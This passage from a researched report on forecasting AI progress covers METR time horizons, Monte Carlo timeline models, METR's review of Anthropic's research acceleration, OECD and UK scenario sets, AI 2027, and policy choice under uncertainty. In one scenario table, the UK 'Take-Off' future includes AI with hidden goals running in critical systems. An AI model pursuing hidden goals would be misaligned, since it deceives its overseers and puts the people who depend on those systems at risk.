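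The experts did come to agree more in one respect, as the share whose most likely level was "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. This increase doesn't measure how sure each expert was.

### Has forecasting in general become harder?

The main news in 2026 from tournaments with thousands of questions was about the forecasters rather than about whether events had become harder to predict. AI systems became about as accurate as top human forecasters in the tournaments on Metaculus and on ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

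This doesn't mean that the world became easier to predict. Suppose that an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the forecaster's error about the odds. If chance contributes 0.10 one year and 0.13 the next, the world has become 30% harder to predict by this measure. But if forecasters also halve their error from 0.06 to 0.03, the average score is 0.16 in both years and doesn't show the change. AI systems have improved very quickly, so their scores are especially poor evidence of whether the world has become harder to predict.

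Comparing AI with humans on the same questions is a good way to measure skill because both face the same difficulty. For the same reason, the comparison can't show whether the questions have become harder. If AI and humans at parity both lost accuracy equally, they would still be at parity.

The questions also change from year to year, because people write them about whatever is in doubt at the time. Once models score near 100% on a benchmark, organisers move to a harder one, and questions can disappear altogether, as happened with OpenAI's persuasion rating. A tournament that swapped easy questions for hard ones would show worse scores even if the world had become no less predictable. Under the formula, an ideal forecaster's expected penalty is 0.09 on a question with a true probability of 10% and 0.21 on one with 30%.

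Parity also leaves open how much better forecasts could get. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that trained human teams are already close to the limit set by chance, AI systems should level off near the best humans. A clear AI lead on the same questions would instead show that some of what looked like chance was lack of knowledge. The 2026 results fit either outcome, because AI systems would match people before overtaking them.

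To measure changes in predictability, researchers would have to keep both the questions and the forecaster the same. They could ask the same unchanged AI model the same kinds of question every year, such as whether unemployment will be higher in three months, and give it the same amount of recent news. If its errors grew, a change in the model's skill could not be the reason, but the world might have become less like its training data rather than harder to predict.

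Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng's index already does something similar for the US economy up to a year ahead, because it applies one method to the same series throughout. The index fell slightly during 2025.

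## Trend extrapolation and simulation models

Scores measure how far past forecasts missed. To estimate how far a forecast for 2027 or 2028 could miss, many AI forecasters fit a trend line to past measurements, extend it, and work out how widely the outcome could scatter around it.

The best-known trend is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, and rates each task by how long the people took. If t is the length of a task and H the horizon, success falls roughly along the curve

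P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where β measures how quickly longer tasks become harder. At t = H the probability is one half. Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, but the record at 80% success was still only 1.5 hours in April.

### From a line to a distribution

Some of the spread comes from measurement. METR averages the times of the people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all horizons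 by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. With a doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves any date on the line by about five months. A bias that grew with task length would be worse. It could arise if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

Individual models also score above or below the trend line. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case later models could fall back toward the trend. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* notes that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may have just caught up. It also argues that one model's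 score should barely change anyone's estimate of the trend.

The ECI line, which rises 14 points a year from o1-mini's score of 136.6, had reached about 167 by November 2026. That month Epoch AI scored the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, which was 7 points, or half a year, ahead of the line. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a 7-point miss is equivalent to a horizon 2.6 times as long as expected.

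Such a miss could be scatter or the start of a steeper trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared several curves by fitting each to part of the data and testing it on the rest. On three of four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall. Several other accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

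### One year at two doubling times

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every 7 months. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the more recent models imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the two rates give these projections:

| Doubling time | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon in February 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 39 hours | 420 hours |
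| 3.5 months | 129 hours | 15,000 hours |

The projections differ by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 35 after three. Counting in doublings makes this spread easier to compare with the other sources. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings. The table assumes 0.5 doublings for the scatter of a single model and a probability of one half for each doubling time.

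| Source of spread | Variance after 1 year | Variance after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the starting horizon | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Scatter of one model around the line | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Doubt about the doubling time | 0.73 | 6.61 |
| Total | 1.85 | 7.72 |

Uncertainty about the doubling time accounts for 40% of the variance in one-year forecasts and 86% in three-year forecasts. Better measurement would therefore mainly improve short-term forecasts.

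Published ranges can be narrower than this. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the record at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That range implies a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings, less than the measurement error for Opus 4.6 alone. By early March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

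### The AI Futures Project's model

A projection with one uncertain rate needs only simple arithmetic. When many inputs are uncertain, forecasters use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each input, runs the model, records the result and repeats the process. After thousands of runs, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results form an 80% prediction interval.

The AI Futures Project uses a model of this kind to date the automated coder. In outline, it works as follows:

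1. The forecaster starts from METR's measured time horizons at 80% success.
2. The forecaster chooses a distribution for the current doubling time. In April 2026, Kokotajlo had a median of 4 months and Lifland 4.5.
3. The forecaster chooses a distribution for the horizon that an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo's median was one year of human work.
4. The model lets AI speed up its own development, first by writing code for researchers and later by helping to choose experiments, so progress accelerates.
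5. The computer draws values from the distributions, finds the date when AI reaches the required horizon, and repeats.

Nine runs are enough to show where the spread comes from. Suppose that the doubling time is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 6 months, and the requirement two months, one year or six years of work. These ranges are invented for the example. With 2,000 working hours in a year, getting from 1.5 hours to the requirement takes 7.8, 10.4 or 13.0 doublings. To represent feedback, let each doubling take a fraction q of the time of the one before. If the first takes d months, n doublings take

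d · (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

The table gives the number of months from April 2026 until AI meets the requirement if the doubling time stays constant. The figures in brackets are for the case where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (q = 0.9).

| First doubling | Two months' work required | One year's work | Six years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 23 (17) | 31 (20) | 39 (22) |
| 4 months | 31 (22) | 42 (27) | 52 (30) |
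| 6 months | 47 (34) | 62 (40) | 78 (45) |

With a constant doubling time, the middle result is 42 months, or autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median in April was mid-2028, more than a year earlier. Adding feedback of 10% per doubling happens to give mid-2028 too.

Feedback also narrows the range of dates from 54 months to 28. Once doublings are short, a harder requirement adds little delay. Feedback raises the doubling time's share of the variance from 65% to 85% and lowers the requirement's share from 32% to 14%. The faster doubling time also mattered most in Kokotajlo's April revision. Without feedback, shortening it from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by about 18 months, three times as much as lowering the requirement does.

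### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The rate of progress drives much of the spread, so METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models very roughly twice as fast as before affects every forecast of this kind. The main published evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include unreleased models, and according to Mowshowitz, the estimate was about 1.7 without the newest of them.

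METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, conducted about 15 interviews, and examined data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. They guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. In informal polls, employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but Infobae notes that METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

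The confidence interval leaves out part of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look too fast.

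Outsiders can't check most of the case. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

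Mother Jones describes concerns about METR's independence, since AI companies decide how much access it gets. METR takes no money from these companies. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw.

Critics also question how general the speedup is. AECI covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Two weeks later, METR's update of its time horizons, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included work that needs more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading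 philosophical arguments.

The cause of the speedup is in dispute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Training compute, which METR ruled out, is a separate input. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

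To double the rate of progress, AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5 if research compute stayed on its previous trend, but only by 2 if compute grew in proportion to labour. After allowing for this extra compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a measure similar to AECI, according to Mother Jones, which is further evidence against a general doubling. Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that agents improved quickly between March and October. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours.

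METR's estimate could also be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

### A longer upper tail

Doubling the pace of progress raises the expected level of AI, but its effect on the upper tail depends on whether the speedup compounds. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it could. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and research compute matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Discoveries also get harder to make, so Cotra puts the speedup of Anthropic's researchers at perhaps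 10 times by now. If better models increase this speedup further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Suppose three futures are possible, and progress is measured in years at the old pace. If the pace starts at twice the old one and then doubles every year, total progress after h years is 2 · (2^h − 1) / ln 2.

| Pace from now on | Progress after 1 year | Progress after 3 years |
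|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old pace | 1 | 3 |
| Stays at twice the old pace | 2 | 6 |
| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles every year | 2.9 | 20 |

If the steady doubled pace has a probability of 50% and the other two futures 25% each, median progress over three years is 6 and the mean is 8.8. The compounding case accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance. After one year, it has produced less than 1.5 times as much progress as the steady case, so even good measurements in late 2027 might not show which future is occurring.

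The source of the speedup therefore affects the tail of the forecast as well as how credit is assigned. Each better model can accelerate the next if most of the speedup comes from AI. Tadepalli argues that much of it comes from buying more research compute, in which case it depends on spending that can't double every year for long. Kokotajlo found METR's evidence persuasive, and Mother Jones quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 after all.

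### From AI ability to economic output

Economic models have to translate a forecast of AI's ability into a forecast of economic output. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE, 2025) does this with a feedback loop. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which determines the share of work tasks that AI can do. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Users can change the assumptions in an online version and compare the resulting growth paths.

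A much simpler calculation shows how uncertainty travels through such a model. Let effective compute grow tenfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use, and suppose that AI can do every task once effective compute has grown by a factor of 10^X. If the automated share rises evenly until then, it is h/X after h years. If AI's share of the work then costs almost nothing and people move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

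1 / (1 − h/X)

| Growth in effective compute needed for full automation | Output after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1.20 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10⁹ | 1.13 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 10¹² | 1.09 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

These figures are far too high as forecasts, because the calculation leaves out slow adoption and shortages of chips, buildings and power. GATE includes costs that slow investment. The growing spread is more instructive than the levels. The highest and lowest output differ by 10% after one year, but by a factor of 3.5 after five. The steady US growth of 2023 to 2026 is therefore compatible with large uncertainty about AI's ability, and gives little assurance about 2030. In GATE's full loop, faster growth also generates more money to invest in AI, which widens the gap further.

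### Errors in the model itself

A simulation's prediction interval covers only the uncertainty that its builders included. By the law of total variance, a forecaster who is unsure which model is right must add the variance between the models' average results to the average variance within each model. In the nine-run example, the forecast has a standard deviation of 9 months if the forecaster is certain of the 10% feedback, and 15 months if the forecaster thinks feedback and constant doublings are equally likely. In the second case, 29% of the variance comes from uncertainty about which model is right. Past data can't yet settle that question. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in AI's abilities, exponential growth or anything in between.

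The parameters also depend on judgement. Nobody has observed an automated coder, so forecasters must guess the time horizon it would need. More random draws would make the percentiles smoother but would not correct a bad guess.

Naam objects that the time horizon measures the wrong thing. He compared benchmark-based estimates with records of real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, he finds that AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and that horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. A constant ratio of 33 would equal a lag of about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, which forecasters could correct for. Naam believes that the gap is widening. If so, the trend's slope is wrong too, and the error grows the further ahead forecasters look.

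OpenAI's figures are a partial check on that slope. By October its agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks of two to four hours in March, so the length of task they could do at a given low success rate had at least doubled in seven months. Doubling every four months would have multiplied it by 3.4. The figures are compatible with either rate, and they come from much lower success rates than the 80% that Naam uses.

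The modellers accept part of this criticism. Kokotajlo grants that METR's trend has flaws but considers it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark tasks could differ greatly from real ones. The AI Futures Project also compares events with its earlier predictions and publishes its revisions, so critics can test its forecasts.

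In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent teams outside the AI companies do more of that testing. These teams would challenge the central assumptions of influential models, publish how the results change with each input, and compare predictions with outcomes as they occur. Too few forecasts of advanced AI have resolved to show whether the forecasters are calibrated. In the meantime, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use the models to identify futures worth preparing for, and not to build plans around a single date.

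## Scenarios as a way to represent uncertainty

A simulation can produce a thousand possible arrival dates for some kind of AI without describing the world on any of them. A scenario adds that description by following one course of events from the present to a chosen year. It includes details that a health ministry, for example, needs before it can decide what to do, such as roughly how many people would use the AI, who would own it and whether it would be safe.

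Most official exercises on AI offer several contrasting stories without probabilities. Other sets of scenarios include probabilities, such as the three levels of progress in the survey of 69 economists. *AI 2027* tells one story in great detail. Stories without probabilities don't form a distribution and have no variance, so they can't be used to measure how spread out the likely outcomes are.

### How to build a set

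The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a typical method. The office advises ministers, and it built its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts:

1. They chose five drivers that were both important and very uncertain: AI's capability, access to it, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
2. They gave each driver two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
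3. They checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that didn't make sense together. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and informative.
4. They wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

The 2026 update makes job losses a sixth driver and scores each driver from 1 to 5. In principle that allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the office again describes five of them. Other scenario sets are simpler. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses two drivers, AI advances and trends in talent.

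A set of scenarios also needs early signs, which are events that would show one scenario becoming more likely than the others. Sarma and colleagues tie each sign to a question that divides forecasters. The share of AI research that AI does helps show whether AI progress could accelerate itself, while depth of adoption and productivity figures help show how fast AI is spreading. They warn against signs that trigger a policy automatically, since AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks without much change in policy. But they do recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own.

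### The OECD's four paths

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), presents four paths for AI progress. The team reviewed research up to October 2025, interviewed nine experts and extended METR's time-horizon trends. The table shows their rules and results for software tasks.

| Path | Rule for the length of task | Length in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
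|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

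Starting from about 2 hours, the rules give these task lengths only if a day means 24 hours of work, so 2 days is more than a normal working week. "More than a month" is a broad range. Under the same rule, task length on the accelerating path would double about 16 times by mid-2030 and reach tasks that take a person decades.

Hobbs and colleagues consider all four paths plausible and assign no probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly expected something like slowing or continued progress, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was possible. Some considered superintelligence by 2030 plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within several decades.

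METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, the month the paper came out, and even the low end of its interval was above the stalled path's figure for 2030. Starting from 2 hours in late 2025, the continuing path would take 18 months to reach 12 hours and the accelerating path 17, so software ability was ahead of all four paths within a few months. A planner can no longer use the stalled path's software figure as the low end for 2030, although progress could still stall later at a higher level, as Hobbs and colleagues allow.

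Other abilities lagged, including those needed for the judgement-based work in METR's later tests. Hobbs and colleagues anticipated such unevenness in variations on their paths. In one, AI becomes much better at coding and proving theorems but can't transfer this skill to other work.

### The British government's five futures

The UK set covers more of society. The table summarises its five stories for 2030.

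| Scenario | AI compared with people | Economy and jobs | Security and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little extra growth, few jobs lost | Defences mostly keep up with attacks |
| Open Frontier | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Modest extra growth, considerable job losses | Freely available models, widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | A boom with many new jobs | Allies share safety standards |
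| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Large gains, but many office workers displaced | AI is mostly safe, but profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses | An arms race, and AI with hidden goals in critical systems |

The Government Office for Science does not assign likelihoods to its scenarios. It also assumes no new action by the UK government, so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario.

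Events have already cast doubt on the minimum score for capability, which describes AI that supports scientific discoveries but can't drive breakthroughs on its own. Three months after the office published this, OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The US labour market, however, still looked more like Slow Burn, with unemployment at 4.0% in November. The office says the real future will combine elements of several scenarios.

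*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), covers a wider range. Its five scenarios run from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them partly to provoke thought, so their range shows what planners should consider but doesn't measure how widely outcomes are likely to vary.

### *AI 2027*: one story with a date

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI companies automating their own research as progress speeds up, and its dates draw on the group's timeline models. Kokotajlo had written a rougher scenario in 2021. He and Lifland say that in it he correctly anticipated the rise of chatbots, models that reason in steps, limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. They don't list what he got wrong, so these successes are only weak evidence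 that the 2021 scenario was accurate.

Their notes also explain that *AI 2027* depicts roughly their mode, the single most likely date, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The mode and median can differ a lot when a distribution has a long tail of late years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then, so a scenario set in that year would have a 73% chance of being too early. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

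Many news outlets nevertheless reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction. Ord fears that if 2027 passes without the events the scenario describes, people will dismiss its authors and perhaps everyone who worries about the same risks.

So far AI has progressed only somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, but Kokotajlo, the lead author, has changed his forecasts a lot. Sarma and colleagues report that his dates moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025, and METR's findings about Anthropic then led him to return to 2027. These dates are for slightly different milestones, but anyone who had planned around one of them would have had to redo the plan within a year or so.

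Ord turns Kokotajlo's distribution into a set of cases with probabilities by asking which US presidential term transformative AI would arrive in:

| Presidential term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| 2029 to 2033 | 35% |
| 2033 to 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who prepared only for the most likely scenario would ignore the others, which have a combined probability of 65%. A set of scenarios with probabilities can't describe the world in as much detail as *AI 2027* does, but a planner can use it in calculations, and another forecaster can dispute a particular number.

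### RAND's review of the field

Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, trend lines and models based on computing power, and found that most of them had moved toward earlier dates for human-level AI. They rate the direction of this movement as fairly reliable and any specific year as unreliable. Besides the lack of independent checks on influential models, they name four gaps:

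- **Too few scored forecasts.** They want tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, to find out which forecasters deserve more weight. In an earlier exercise by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, results on some benchmarks fell far out in the upper tail of the predicted distributions.
- **Tests that wear out.** Scores on a well-known exam covering 57 subjects rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, after which the exam could barely tell the best models apart.
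- **No tested model of economic effects.** Computer scientists forecast abilities and economists forecast growth, but nobody has a validated way to get from one to the other.
- **No live monitoring.** The most useful data, such as how much of a company's research AI performs, belongs to the companies.

The third gap affects every scenario set in this section, because each scenario depends on assumptions about how AI's abilities change jobs and growth. For example, the link between capable AI and an economic boom in a UK scenario is based on expert judgement.

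RAND's review largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, though at varying rates. It acknowledges that a new AI winter is possible and would substantially change the outlook, but it doesn't develop a scenario in which AI stagnates.

### What a set of stories can hide

Every detail makes a story less probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A)

which can't be larger than P(A). In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, AI shares fall sharply that year, populist parties campaign against AI and hostile states send AI agents to persuade voters. Suppose that a slowdown has a probability of 30% and that each of the other three events has a 50% chance, given the ones before it. The full story then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5³, or about 4%. Yet the details also make it easier to imagine, and people sometimes judge a detailed story more likely than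 a vague one that includes it. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

A small set of scenarios can also look complete when it isn't. The UK scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. The office admits that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption, but none of its five scenarios describes this, although it is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The set also leaves out a standstill in AI progress, since even the lowest capability score represents AI substantially better than today's. A department that tested a policy against all five scenarios could think it had covered every possibility and still be unprepared for either case.

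When a set of scenarios has no probabilities, readers may treat them all as equally likely. The OECD's readers would then give acceleration 25% and the UK's readers would give Take-Off 20%, only because the OECD has four scenarios and the UK has five. The weights make a large difference to the spread, since the OECD's paths end at 1, 4.6, 8.2 and about 16 doublings from 2 hours.

| Weights on the four OECD paths | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance |
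|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 7.4 doublings | 5.6 doublings | 31 |
| 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 6.8 doublings | 3.8 doublings | 15 |

The second row is closer to what the consulted experts expected, and its variance is less than half as large. Two readers of the same paper could disagree this much about how uncertain the future is without realizing that they disagree.

When there are three scenarios, readers may take the middle one as the forecast and the other two as its margins of error. The economists in the survey gave moderate progress a 47% chance. They may have believed that, but moderate progress could also have seemed the safe answer because it sat between "slow" and "rapid". The OECD's four scenarios have no middle one. The UK set has a middle level of capability but splits it into two scenarios, one good for workers and one bad, so neither looks like a neutral default.

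### The case for leaving out probabilities

Defenders of scenarios accept that a detailed story is unlikely to come true exactly. They treat it as an example of a class of futures, and Hobbs and colleagues call their paths "scenario classes". In the Slow Burn example, a planner would then plan around the 30% probability of a slowdown and use the other details to find weak points in a policy. Details also make a story easier to check. The AI Futures Project could grade *AI 2027* only because the scenario described specific events.

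The Government Office for Science defends not giving probabilities by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't even know the range of possible outcomes. It argues that more data or calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty, and that an invented percentage would not help. Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AI with defence planning. Officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because it is plausible, would have serious consequences and takes a long time to prepare for.

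These are good reasons to examine a case, but they don't determine how much to spend on preparing for it. A ministry that pays £1 billion to prevent a loss of £20 billion acts as if the loss had a probability of at least 5%, even if nobody has stated that number. If a scenario comes without probabilities, its readers have to supply them, usually with less knowledge of the subject. A rough range is often enough, since a ministry that would make the same choice at 5% and at 20% doesn't need to know which is right.

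Probabilities alone are not much use either. Sarma and colleagues note that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their own actions would change it. They recommend forecasting what would happen under each policy, and suggest that scenario writers and forecasters work together on these forecasts.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks most people should spread their probability for the arrival of transformative AI over many years, instead of taking a side in forecasters' debate over whether it is near or far away. Well-informed experts disagree, and anyone with a narrow distribution has to assume that most of the others are wrong. Many of these experts, including Kokotajlo, have wide distributions themselves. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

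This argument is strongest against people who are confident without special evidence. It is less useful for deciding exactly how wide a forecast's range should be, because experts who read the same papers and use the same trend lines can all be wrong in the same way. Even a range that combines their views might be too narrow.

Ord warns officials against two mistakes in responding to such uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree, which they probably won't do before the event happens.

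Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. Late arrival calls for different preparation, since the leading companies, the chip supply and the politics of AI could all have changed by 2035, making plans that depend on today's conditions less useful. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while specialists in AI safety may be neglecting the later dates.

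A wide distribution also leaves room for slow projects. Let p be the probability that transformative AI arrives before a project pays off, and suppose that the project is worthless if it does. The project is then better than a quick alternative if its value, when it succeeds, is more than

1 / (1 − p)

times as large. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time. The book then needs to be worth 1.25 times as much as the quick alternative. Under Kokotajlo's probabilities, a project that pays off in January 2033 has p = 63% and needs to be worth 2.7 times as much. Ord considers ratios of that size fairly common between a person's best option and the next, but adds that safety work done now has an extra advantage, since fewer people are doing it than will be later.

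### A choice between two policies

Suppose a government must decide how to prepare for job losses from AI. It can wait and rely on existing benefits, or build a large system of retraining and income support now. Sarma and colleagues point out that such a system takes years of legislation and administration, so a government that starts after the layoffs will be late. The costs below, in billions of pounds, are invented and include the harm to workers.

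| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Build now | 15 | 15 | 20 |

The government needs probabilities to compare expected costs. The next table uses two probability distributions over the three scenarios, one narrow and one wide. If the scenarios are evenly spaced by the speed of AI progress, both distributions have the same average speed.

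| Probabilities (slow, continued, fast) | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of building now |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 10%, 80%, 10% | 14 | 15.5 |
| Wide: 30%, 40%, 30% | 22 | 16.5 |

Moving from the narrow distribution to the wide one changes the cheaper option from waiting to building, even though expected AI progress is no faster on average. Compared with continued progress, slow progress saves a waiting government only £10 billion, while fast progress costs it an extra £50 billion, so shifting probability equally to both extremes raises the expected cost of waiting. If each extreme has probability p, the expected cost in billions of pounds is 10 + 40p for waiting and 15 + 5p for building. Building therefore becomes cheaper when p exceeds one in seven, or about 14%.

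A government that doesn't trust any probabilities can instead compare policies by their regret. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best policy for that scenario.

| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Build now | 15 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

Building now is the better choice under this rule because its worst regret is smaller. But the choice would be the same whether fast progress had a probability of 30% or 0.1%, and it would change to waiting if the fast scenario were left out of the set. Whoever chooses the scenarios therefore largely determines the policy, which is a good reason to ask how the scenarios were selected.

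The government might also have an intermediate option, which is to spend £3 billion on laws and administration now and expand the system only when early signs of job losses appear. Suppose this costs 3, 11 and 30 in the three scenarios if the signs come in time. The expected cost is then 12.1 under the narrow distribution and 14.3 under the wide one, and the worst regret is 10, so this option is better than both others by every measure. But if the signs come too late, the cost under fast progress rises to 63. Under the wide distribution, the intermediate option has a lower expected cost than building now only if the chance of timely signs under fast progress is at least 78%. Sarma and colleagues caution that on the shortest timelines, there may be little time to watch the evidence and adjust.

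## Experiments and practice in communicating uncertainty

A wide distribution of outcomes can change which policy is cheaper, but policymakers can only take this into account if they know the distribution is wide. Forecasters often leave out the width, partly because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty.

### Do ranges cost trust?

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested that fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

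The table pools the four online experiments. Effects are in standard deviations of people's answers, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Effect compared with a bare number | Number with a range | Number with a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

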